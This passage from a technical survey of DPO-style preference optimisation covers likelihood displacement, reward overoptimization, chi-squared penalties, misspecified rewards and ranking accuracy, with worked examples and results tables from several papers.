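This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. The network summarises the text so far in a hidden vector h. Each token z has its own vector W_z, and its score is the dot product W_z · h. When training widens the margin between a preferred token w and a rejected token l, it moves h in the direction W_w − W_l. This also changes the score of every other token z, in proportion to W_z · (W_w − W_l).

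Suppose each vector had only one entry, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h in the direction −1 − (−2) = 1. If h moves by 1, the score of "No" falls by 1 and that of "Never" falls by 2, so the margin between them improves as intended. But the score of "Yes" rises by 1, because the vectors for the two negative answers largely cancel when subtracted and the remainder points towards "Yes".

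Real vectors have thousands of entries, and training also changes the token vectors themselves, which helps the preferred token. Displacement is therefore not inevitable, but it is more likely when the two responses are similar. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with a centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden vectors along the preferred and the rejected response, the score is

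H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

The score is derived from a simplified model in which training can adjust every hidden vector freely. On two standard preference datasets, it still identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while other similarity measures did not.

Their most worrying result came from using preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a test made of such requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, as probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this, and worked better than adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses.

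### Quality as the model moves away

A fall in the preferred responses' probability does not show whether the model has become worse overall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes in RLHF as a policy is optimised harder. They used one reward model in place of human labellers, trained a second on its labels, and tracked the first model's score while optimising a policy against the second. Later work fitted the same kind of curve to DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit.

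In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC's hinge loss, each with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL(π‖π_ref) increased. With a weak penalty, models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, so overfitting through repeated passes cannot explain the decline that followed.

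The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fits these results well. If d is the square root of the divergence, it has the form

quality = d(a − b log d)

for constants a and b fitted to the runs, and it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). It halved the error of a curve quadratic in the divergence itself, though a curve quadratic in d did about as well. The data therefore establish the rise and fall better than they establish this exact formula.

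The smallest model moved furthest from the reference and started to decline almost at once. IPO declined least, with little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters, and it ended closer to the reference than DPO at the same β. This is partly because the same β is a stronger penalty in IPO than in DPO. IPO's smaller distance does not show that it produces better summaries than DPO when both are equally far from the reference, and Tang and colleagues found little such difference.

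Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs was clearly related to the win rate, so these measurements were of little use for detecting the decline. This would be expected if the damage happens on responses outside the training pairs. Response length contributed to the damage, since the weaker models' implicit rewards depended more heavily on it, but correcting for length did not stop the decline.

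### When both probabilities ought to fall

In the same 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues argue that some drop in the probability of the preferred responses is normal. Engineers often fine-tune the reference on these responses first, so they resemble draws from the reference. The average of log(π/π_ref) over them is then roughly −KL(π_ref‖π), which starts at zero and must become negative as the model moves away from the reference. In their runs, the win rate improved at first as this average fell, and declined only after it fell further.

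Song and colleagues object that the preferred and rejected responses together are more likely to resemble the reference than the preferred ones alone. Their alternative explanation is that the best response may be missing from the data. A model that generalises correctly should then shift probability from both responses in a pair to a better one.

Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, described by the feature pairs (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The dataset compares only the first two. The paper prints the reward weights as 10 and 1, which would make the unseen third response the worst and contradict the intended conclusion. Swapping the weights gives the case the paper describes, with rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. A model whose scores are linear in the features can learn from the first two responses that the second feature is valuable, and apply this to the third. Starting from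 equal probabilities, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives the third response a probability of 0.989. The model is much better overall, even though the probability of the preferred second response falls from 0.333 to 0.011.

A simulation with 100 responses and 16 features gave the same pattern. The comparisons covered only the first 50 responses and left out the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the unseen best response.

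They then repeated the DPO run with 500 unrelated responses, so that nothing learned about one applied to another. Half of the responses were absent from the data. These gained probability on average, although DPO had no information about their quality. This second result may depend on the set-up. If each response has its own softmax score and all scores start equal, plain gradient descent raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, and the absent responses lose probability.

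Likelihood displacement is thus a sign of extrapolation, and whether it helps depends on the direction. In the feature example, the difference between the two responses points towards a better third response, but in the example with "No" and "Never" it points towards the opposite answer. The DPO loss cannot distinguish the two cases, because it neither includes the third response nor penalises the model for producing it.

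### A KL penalty on fresh samples

Song and colleagues' remedy is to put the missing term back. Their Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) minimises

DPO loss + λ KL(π‖π_ref)

where λ sets the strength of the added penalty. At each step the model answers some prompts, and the software computes log(π/π_ref) for those answers. It multiplies each value, held fixed, by the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which gives the correct gradient of the KL penalty. The fresh answers need no labels, so HyPO trains neither a reward model nor a value function.

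In 2024 Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as judge and three random seeds per setting.

| Pythia model | Method | Win rate | KL(π‖π_ref), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.17% | 44.90 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.44% | 27.07 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.39% | 68.95 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.50% | 48.98 |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a divergence of 69 nats means that the larger DPO model had diverged from the reference by an average of at least 1.3 nats per token. HyPO reduced the divergence and improved the summaries, as the theory predicts. It also kept the model closer to the reference when training continued for five passes. But the HyPO model still ended 49 nats away, so the added term, with λ at only 0.0001, limited the divergence but did not keep the model near the reference.

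Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained for general chat, scored 30.7 on the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 with HyPO and 28.4 with DPO. This comparison is less informative because HyPO also penalised length. Sampling also slowed training. The summarisation runs took four to five hours instead of one to two, and the chat run took 18 hours instead of three. Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO's win rate remains below PPO's, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better. The missing KL term therefore explains at most part of the difference between DPO and RLHF.

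### Would an exact KL penalty be enough?

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the KL penalty is too weak even when training enforces it perfectly. The penalty averages the logarithm of π/π_ref, and logarithms grow slowly. Suppose a response has probability 10⁻⁹ under the reference and 0.1 under the trained model, and the other responses keep their original proportions. The response is now 100 million times as likely, but KL(π‖π_ref) is only 1.75 nats.

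Such a response is where the learned reward is least trustworthy, since a sample of a billion responses would contain it about once. To measure the risk, Huang and colleagues use a coverage coefficient, the average of the ratio itself over the trained model's responses:

C^π = Σ π(y|x)²/π_ref(y|x)

again averaged over prompts. It equals 1 when the policy matches the reference and 5 when the policy always gives a response whose reference probability is 0.2. In the example with the rare response it is about 10 million.

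The coefficient limits how much the reward error can grow when the model moves away from the reference. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error on the policy's responses is at most √C^π times the root-mean-square error on the reference's responses. If the root-mean-square error is 0.01, the limit is 0.022 when C^π is 5 and about 32 when C^π is 10 million, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1.

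Huang and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example that has four responses. In the version below, their parameter n, which is also the number of labelled pairs, is 1,000.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.0005 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0.499 | 0 | 0 |

If the 1,000 pairs come from the reference, there is about a 14% chance that none contains B or C. The true and the mistaken reward then fit the data equally well. If the learner learns the mistaken one, the optimal policy under the KL penalty at β = 0.05 gives C 95.7% of the time and A 4.3%. Its expected true reward is 0.02, whereas always giving A, which the data cover well, would get 0.5.

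DPO and RLHF both reach this policy because it is the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective for the reward they have learned. Sampling from the model and enforcing the KL penalty perfectly would still give the same policy. The policy also shows likelihood displacement, since A and D, the only responses in the data, both become less likely than under the reference.

Raising β to 0.2 cuts C's probability to 1.1%, but a strong penalty can limit improvement on other prompts. Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which A is better than the alternatives by only about 0.05. At β = 0.2, the policy gives A 56% of the time on this prompt, only slightly more than the reference's 50%. They prove that no choice of β solves both problems well. With a fixed positive probability, the policy's shortfall relative to always giving A is at least of order 1/log n, where n is the number of pairs.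 Another penalty can reduce it to order 1/√n. For a million pairs, these quantities are 0.07 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

### From log z to z + log z

The better penalty is based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over responses sampled from the reference policy. This equals (C^π − 1)/2, so penalising it directly penalises the coverage coefficient C^π.

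The change to the DPO loss follows from a general rule. Write z for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and let the penalty be β times the average of some convex function f(z) over the reference's responses. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another must leave the objective unchanged. This requires

r(y) = β f′(z) + a constant

where f′ is the derivative of f and the constant is the same for every response to the prompt. The constant cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference between two rewards, just as β log Z does in DPO. For the KL penalty f(z) is z log z, whose derivative is log z + 1, and the result is the DPO loss. According to Huang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues introduced this generalisation, known as f-DPO, in 2023.

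The χ² divergence alone does not meet the conditions of the rule. Its function ½(z − 1)² has the derivative z − 1, which stays finite as z falls to zero. The optimal policy may then give a bad response exactly zero probability, and at that boundary the equation for the reward no longer holds. Huang and colleagues therefore add the two penalties:

f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z

f′(z) = (z − 1) + (log z + 1) = z + log z

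The derivative of the KL part goes to minus infinity at zero, which keeps every probability positive. The resulting method, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), replaces log z with z + log z for both responses in the DPO loss. It also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards to a fixed range.

When z is large, z + log z grows almost in proportion to z, so a modest ratio can represent a high reward. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the KL penalty lets the optimal policy multiply a response's probability by up to e²⁰, or 485 million. With the mixed penalty, the limit is of order 1 + 1/β, or 21. In the four-response example with the mistaken reward, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 gives C 0.5% of the time and A 99.4%. The reward is still wrong, but it has little effect on the policy because there is so little evidence for C.

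Huang and colleagues prove that the number of labels χPO needs to compete with a given policy depends on that policy's coverage coefficient. The number DPO needs depends on the largest coefficient among all the policies under consideration. Researchers call a guarantee like χPO's pessimistic because the method in effect assumes the worst about responses that the data do not cover.

The χPO guarantee relies on an assumption that the loss does not enforce outside the training pairs. When both responses in a pair have become much less likely, z is close to zero for each, so z + log z is nearly the same as log z. The χPO loss then barely differs from the DPO loss, and it still has no term for a third response that has gained the probability. The proof excludes this case by assuming that implicit rewards are bounded for every policy the model can represent and every possible response, but the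 clipping in the loss acts only on the pairs. Huang and colleagues point out that the policy they are looking for satisfies such a bound, so the assumption does not rule it out. However, the new loss alone cannot keep an unrestricted model near the reference.

### How χPO performs

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, three random seeds and GPT-4o as judge. The table gives win rates in per cent.

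| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual setting, β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO does better when training runs too long or the penalty is too small, and its advantage is very large at β = 0.005. But the same β gives a stronger penalty in χPO, and its models stayed closer to the reference, so the rows do not compare the methods at equal distances from it. The best results for the two methods are 56.5 and 55.8. The experiment shows that χPO is much less sensitive to poor settings than DPO, but not that it produces a better model when both are well tuned.

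### Adding a supervised loss

A simpler and more common remedy is to add a supervised loss that raises the log-probability of selected responses. Some versions use the preferred responses in the dataset, which directly opposes likelihood displacement. The version that Huang and colleagues analyse uses responses from the reference policy. Up to a constant, this loss is a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence that Fisch and colleagues added to DPO.

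This penalty discourages the model from moving probability away from responses the reference favours, but it is insensitive to where that probability goes. In the first example of this section, the policy that outputs C 90% of the time has a KL(π_ref‖π) of about 2.4 nats, whether C's reference probability is 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴⁰.

Earlier proofs showed that DPO with this supervised loss is pessimistic in the same sense as χPO. The proofs start from a method that chooses the policy with the best result under the least favourable reward consistent with the data. To get a simple loss, they reverse the order of the two steps, finding the best policy for each reward and then the least favourable reward. Huang and colleagues point out that this reversal is valid when the set of possible rewards is convex, meaning that any average of two rewards in the set is also in it. The rewards that a neural network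 can express generally do not form a convex set.

In the four-response example, when the data contain neither B nor C, the policies derived from the true and the mistaken reward have the same DPO loss. They also have the same supervised loss, because B and C are equally likely under the reference and the two policies differ only in swapping the probabilities of B and C. Adding the supervised loss to DPO therefore cannot distinguish the two policies, whatever its weight, and the lower bound of order 1/log n still applies.

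This is a worst case with only two possible rewards, and it does not show that a supervised loss is useless for real models. Razin and colleagues' analysis supports the idea that such a loss reduces displacement, although choosing better training pairs was more effective in their refusal experiment. The two results concern different failures. A supervised loss can stop good responses in the data from losing probability, but it provides no information about which of two unseen responses should be more probable.

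### Pessimism without sampling from the model

*LatentCP-DPO*, a later pessimistic version of DPO from 2026, estimates the uncertainty in the rewards instead of inferring it from the distance to the reference. It trains a first policy with DPO on part of the labelled data and uses the rest to check how often that policy's predictions fail. It uses these failures to estimate a range of plausible reward differences for any new pair. It then trains the final policy to predict preferences well under the least favourable difference in that range. For ordinary pairwise labels, this moderates the margins where the evidence is weak.

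The measured gains so far are small. On Nectar, a dataset of ranked responses, the final Qwen3-8B model predicted 66.6% of pairs correctly, against 66.5% for DPO. The sets of rankings needed to include the true ranking at a given rate were 2.8% smaller on average. In theory, the caution can also introduce a bias that more unlabelled data does not remove.

The method can train on many unlabelled responses in addition to the labelled pairs. But it collects these responses in advance, independently of the policy it is training. If that policy starts to favour a response outside the collection, the loss has no term for that response, as in DPO.

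## What does DPO learn when no reward or no available model fits the preferences?

The failures so far come from unanimous labels or responses missing from the data. DPO can also fail even when every pair has unlimited labels and people sometimes disagree. Their preferences may not match any reward, which breaks the Bradley-Terry assumption. Or a reward may fit them, but the model cannot represent the optimal policy for that reward. Statisticians call both problems misspecification, because the truth lies outside the set of answers the method can give.

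### Preferences that no reward fits

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that people prefer one response to another equal the difference between two rewards. Around any three responses these differences cancel:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

The log-odds must therefore sum to zero around every triangle of responses. Wills and colleagues show the converse, that if the log-odds are finite and sum to zero around every triangle, some reward fits them all. One such reward is each response's log-odds against a baseline, which can be any of the responses. The differences between these rewards reproduce all the other comparisons.

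Cyclic preferences violate the condition. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C, and 73% prefer C to A. Each log-odds is about 1, so the sum is about 3.

Preferences with a clear order can also violate Bradley-Terry. Suppose 73% prefer C to B, 73% prefer B to A, and 73% prefer C to A. C is best and A is worst, but the log-odds around the cycle sum to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 instead of 0. Bradley-Terry would require 88% to prefer C to A. Pooling different labellers easily produces this pattern. If half of them follow Bradley-Terry with rewards of 0, 3 and 6 for A, B and C, and the other half choose at random, about 73% of the labels favour C over B and B over A, but only 75% favour C over A.

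Wills and colleagues measure the violation with a quantity they call the triangle-curl, written I. It is the average squared sum of the log-odds around a triangle of three responses drawn independently from the data distribution. They use it to bound the excess loss, which is the gap between the lowest DPO loss and the loss of an ideal predictor that can give each pair any probability. The reward that best fits the log-odds leaves an average squared error of I/3. Because the curvature of the logistic loss is bounded, the excess loss is at most I/24. It is also at least δ²I/6 if all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ.

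The table applies these bounds to the two triangles, with the three responses equally common and δ = 0.2.

| Preferences | Triangle-curl | Lower bound | Actual excess loss | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 2 | 0.013 | 0.074 | 0.083 |
| Ordered | 0.22 | 0.0015 | 0.0074 | 0.0093 |

In the cycle, DPO's optimum is the reference policy at every β, as it was in the earlier cycle with single labels. In the ordered case, the best-fitting rewards are −0.68 for A, 0 for B and 0.68 for C. They understate the preference for C over B (66% instead of 73%) and overstate the preference for C over A (80% instead of 73%), but they rank the responses correctly.

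A larger network can approximate the best-fitting reward more closely, and more data can reduce the estimation error, but neither removes the part of the loss that comes from the triangle-curl. It is unclear how large that part is for real human preferences. Wills and colleagues leave estimating the triangle-curl to future work, and it can't be estimated from a dataset with only one pair per prompt, because such a dataset contains no triangles.

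### The same wrong answer as RLHF

DPO and RLHF can still have the same optimal policy when no reward fits the preferences. Azar and colleagues prove that if some finite reward minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, DPO's optimal policy is the one that maximises the KL-regularised objective for that reward.

The proof uses the correspondence between rewards and policies from DPO's derivation. Under this correspondence, the reward-model loss of any reward equals the DPO loss of its optimal policy. If some policy had a lower DPO loss than the one RLHF finds, its implicit reward would have a lower reward-model loss than the minimiser, which is a contradiction. The argument does not depend on how the labels arose.

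The theorem guarantees that DPO and RLHF optimise the same reward, but that reward can be wrong. In the earlier example, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. If all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting rewards are 1.13 for A, 1.35 for B and 0 for C. These rewards imply that 56% of people prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A, and an exact RLHF run would make the same mistake.

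When Bradley-Terry fails, the best-fitting reward, and so DPO's optimum, also depends on how often labellers compare each pair. In the cycle above, if they almost never compare A with C, the fitted rewards for A, B and C approach 2, 1 and 0. These rewards predict that 88% of people prefer A to C, but 73% actually prefer C. IPO's optimum also depends on the mix of comparisons.

### Projecting the reward onto what the model can express

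Azar and colleagues' theorem assumes that the policy can assign any probability to each response. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) drop this assumption but keep the Bradley-Terry model. A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible prompt-response pairs, so the implicit rewards it can express form a lower-dimensional surface in the space of all rewards. The true reward usually lies off that surface.

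With unlimited labels, the DPO loss on a pair is a constant plus the KL divergence between the true label probabilities, p, and the model's predicted ones, q. DPO therefore minimises

Σ n(y, y′) KL(p(y, y′)‖q(y, y′))

where n(y, y′) is the number of times labellers compared y with y′. Gopalan and colleagues describe this as a projection: DPO finds the point on the surface closest to the true reward, with each pair weighted by its count. If the true reward is on the surface, every term can be zero and the counts do not matter. Otherwise, fitting one pair better can mean fitting another worse, and the counts determine the compromise.

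### How a preference can reverse

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. All three are equally likely under the reference policy. The model has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. C's log-probability is therefore always midway between those of A and B, so no value of θ gives the correct ranking of B first, A second and C last.

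At β = 1, each comparison pulls θ towards a different value:

- A over C has a target margin of 1, which requires θ = 1.
- B over C has a target margin of 2, which requires θ = −2.
- B over A has a target margin of 1, which requires θ = −0.5.

Suppose the data contain 50 comparisons of A with C and only five of each of the other pairs. DPO then settles at θ = 0.40. The probability of B, the best response, falls from 0.33 to 0.21, below that of C, the worst. A's probability rises to 0.47, and the average reward falls from 1.00 to 0.90. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO raises the average reward.

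The table gives the results for both datasets at β = 1. The last row shows the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective within this family of policies.

| Policy | θ, mostly A against C | Average reward | θ, equal counts | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.43 | 1.17 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.97 | −0.10 | 1.03 |
| AuxDPO | −0.50 | 1.20 | −0.50 | 1.20 |
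| Exact optimum | −1.00 | 1.42 | −1.00 | 1.42 |

IPO makes the same error as DPO but moves less. Bounding the target margins does not help a model that can't match them all.

Global coverage does not prevent the failure either. Each response has a reference probability of one third, so no policy can make a response more than three times as likely as it is under the reference. DPO's guarantee under global coverage also requires an accurate implicit reward, which this model can't represent. But the reversal depends on a lopsided dataset. If both responses in each pair were drawn from this uniform reference, the three comparisons would be equally common and DPO would improve the policy.

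### What a separate reward model changes

In this example, RLHF with an unrestricted reward model would learn the rewards 1, 2 and 0 from either dataset, given unlimited labels. Optimising the policy on these rewards would then give θ = −1.00 and raise B's probability to 0.66. With an accurate reward and exact optimisation, RLHF cannot reduce the average reward below the reference's, because the reference has a KL penalty of zero.

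Shi and colleagues constructed an earlier example with the same family of policies but rewards of 1, 1 and 0. With equal counts, DPO stays at the uniform reference for every β. Moving towards A would improve the fit to the comparison of A with C, but worsen the fit to the comparisons of B with A and C. RLHF can instead shift probability from both B and C to A. At θ = 3, the average reward rises from 0.67 to 0.95 and the divergence from the reference is 0.89 nats. At β = 0.1, the gain in reward outweighs the KL penalty. Shi and colleagues also prove that labelling fresh responses from the current policy does not always close this kind of gap, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring DPO closer to RLHF.

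RLHF has the advantage here because its reward model can express rewards that the policy can't. That advantage disappears if the reward model can express only the same rewards as the policy, and DPO has the advantage if the policy can represent the optimum but the reward model can't represent the true reward.

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They compared RLHF with a version of DPO that labels fresh responses during training. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the exact reward, RLHF did better. When they trained the whole policy but only the last block and output layer of the reward model, DPO did better.

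They argue that the policy is usually harder to represent than the reward model. A reward model only has to score a finished response. The optimal policy has to choose each token according to the rewards of all its possible continuations, weighted by how likely the reference is to produce them, so even a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

### How AuxDPO corrects the projection

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, that aims for the RLHF solution without training a reward model. It is based on an approximation that holds close to the reference, where a small change in the weights changes the log-probabilities almost linearly. There, the RLHF solution depends on the reward only through the average of

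r(y) ∇ log π_ref(y)

over the reference's responses. Two rewards with the same average lead to the same policy. The true reward is therefore approximately the implicit reward of the RLHF solution plus an offset δ(y) that does not affect this average.

AuxDPO adds a trainable offset δ(y) to each response's implicit reward in the DPO loss and requires the average of δ(y) ∇ log π_ref(y) to be zero. The model and the offsets together can match any reward, so the solution no longer depends on how often each pair appears. The finished model does not use the offsets.

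In the three-response example, the gradients for A, B and C are 1, −1 and 0. The condition therefore forces A and B to have the same offset but leaves C's offset free. Comparing B with A then gives θ = −0.5, and C's offset absorbs the remaining mismatch. This is half the exact optimum of −1.00, because the approximation is accurate only for large β. At β = 10, AuxDPO gives −0.050 and the exact optimum is −0.053.

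For language models, Gopalan and colleagues use two offsets per training pair and replace the exact condition with a penalty computed on each batch. This takes much more memory than DPO. With an 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, AuxDPO used about 82 GiB on each of the six busiest GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

They tested the method on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options each. They trained one version of each model on pairs of correct and incorrect answers made from MMLU-Pro, and the other on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. DPOP is a version of DPO that discourages lowering the preferred response's probability.

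| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.37 | 25.37 |
| DPO | 27.06 | 46.60 |
| IPO | 31.73 | 47.17 |
| DPOP | 32.64 | 48.25 |
| AuxDPO | 39.26 | 51.95 |

AuxDPO beats DPO by 12 points when the training data come from outside the test benchmark and by 5 points when they come from the same benchmark. A wider test measured how often three models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. AuxDPO did best in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and IPO did better in the other, which used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro.

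### How much this matters for large networks

None of these experiments measures how far the true reward is from the rewards a large network can express, and for human preferences nobody observes the true reward directly. The best indirect evidence comes from a test in which Gopalan and colleagues limited how much of each model could change. AuxDPO's advantage was especially clear when they trained only the last block or a small adapter inside it. This fits the theory, since a more restricted model should suffer more from misspecification.

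AuxDPO also did better when all the weights were trainable, but that gain is harder to attribute to limited capacity. When a network has billions of weights and is trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled responses, the gradients for those responses may be linearly independent. The network could then match any small margins on the training pairs, and only offsets of zero would satisfy AuxDPO's condition exactly. The software adds a small incentive to keep the offsets away from zero, so they may help here for other reasons, such as absorbing some of the errors in individual labels.

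In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit rewards with separate reward models built from the same language models, data and loss. They trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. The implicit rewards were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, but did as well or better on mathematics and code. They attribute the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on specific tokens. Raising the reward of one answer can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or lower it. This failure to generalise from the training data can occur even if the network could represent the true reward.

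Razin and colleagues also show that a policy can rank answers accurately even when it cannot produce good ones. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a graph once and return to the start. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, against 98.0% for a separate reward model, although the policy behind it could not generate a single correct cycle. This result challenges the idea that implicit rewards do worse because the model has to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them.

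## Should a response pair be judged relative to the reference or in absolute terms?

DPO's implicit reward can rank a pair of responses correctly while the model still gives the rejected response more probability. The loss measures only how far training has shifted the odds between the two responses relative to the reference, but users see text sampled from the model. Some researchers therefore want training to continue until the preferred response is more likely than the rejected one. They have changed the DPO loss to encourage this, with good benchmark results. It is less clear whether the reordering causes the improvement, because a good response can be improbable for reasons unrelated to its quality.

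### Two measures of accuracy

Implicit-reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive relative margin. Ranking accuracy is the share with a positive policy margin, meaning the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one.

Suppose β = 1 and the reference margin is −3, so the reference gives the rejected response 20 times as much probability as the preferred one. Training then raises the policy margin to −1. The relative margin is now 2, so the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, but the policy is still 2.7 times as likely to produce the rejected response as the preferred one. The gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.119, so this pair has much less influence on training.

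*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves that the model ranks a pair correctly exactly when the DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(−β × reference margin). In the example, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13, but it must reach 0.049 before the model ranks the pair correctly. If the reference margin were −10, the loss would have to fall to 0.00005.

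The example uses a much larger β than most training runs. At β = 0.1, the same margins give a weight of 0.45, so training on the pair has hardly slowed. The reference margin would have to be −30, and the policy margin −10, for the weight to fall to 0.119. Margins of this size are common because they are sums over all the tokens in a response. Yang and colleagues measured the reference margins of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback and found a standard deviation of 47 nats.

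### How often tuned models misrank pairs

Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of several public models on up to 1,000 pairs from each of several preference datasets. Most of the preference-tuned models scored below 60%. The researchers also calculated the accuracy that each model would have at the exact optimum of the DPO or RLHF objective, where the policy margin is

reference margin + (1/β) log[p/(1 − p)]

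and p is again the fraction of people who prefer the winning response. The table gives their results on the AlpacaFarm validation data, in per cent. The optimum is the median over a range of β, and the last two columns use log-probabilities averaged over tokens.

| Model | Observed, summed | Optimum, summed | Observed, averaged | Optimum, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42 | 99 | 54 | 98 |
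| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42 | 99 | 53 | 97 |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40 | 93 | 54 | 73 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40 | 99 | 53 | 97 |

To see how the gap arises, they trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with three random seeds each. They followed 1,000 of the training pairs in each run. When the validation loss was lowest, the Pythia model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference ranked wrongly. Most of the pairs it ranked correctly were ones the reference had already ranked correctly. The loss still fell steadily, mainly because margins grew on pairs already in the right order.

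In Chen and colleagues' table, the optimum of the DPO objective ranks nearly every pair correctly for three of the four models. Most of the gap in ranking accuracy therefore comes from runs that stop far short of the optimum, which weakens their conclusion that the objective is badly suited to correcting rankings. In Kruzhilov's β sweep, for example, the mean relative margin was about 22 nats at β = 0.075, which is too small a shift to reverse a reference margin of −47.

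With IPO, even the optimum can leave a pair in the wrong order. If the reference margin is below −1/(2β), a model that fits the IPO target exactly still gives the rejected response more probability than the chosen one. At β = 0.1, this applies to every pair with a reference margin below −5 nats. The finite target that keeps IPO close to the reference also stops it from reversing a strong reference preference for the rejected response, even when everyone agrees on the label.

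### Clipping the reference margin

In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call the slowdown on misranked pairs "premature satisfaction". A better reference reduces the problem only a little. They computed reference margins on the UltraFeedback training data for three versions of Llama 3 8B: the base model, a supervised model, and one trained further with SimPO, a method that needs no reference policy. The stronger references had fewer negative margins, but about 45% of the SimPO model's margins were still negative.

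Their method, Hybrid-DPO, replaces a negative reference margin with zero and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged:

−log σ(β[policy margin − max(0, reference margin)])

The method, abbreviated HyPO, is unrelated to Song and colleagues' HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on fresh samples. In the example with β = 1, the weight at a policy margin of −1 rises from 0.119 to 0.73. It falls to 0.5 only when the two responses are equally likely under the policy.

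Yuan and colleagues trained four models on UltraFeedback and compared their answers with those of older GPT-4 models, using GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows win rates in per cent, with the AlpacaEval 2 figures corrected for answer length.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | SimPO | Hybrid-DPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | SimPO | Hybrid-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 22.6 | 27.3 | 32.8 | 7.9 | 11.2 | 13.9 |
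| Mistral 7B, instruct | 35.1 | 38.4 | 38.9 | 15.4 | 20.5 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 24.3 | 30.7 | 34.7 | 23.0 | 30.1 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.9 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 31.5 | 32.1 | 35.2 |

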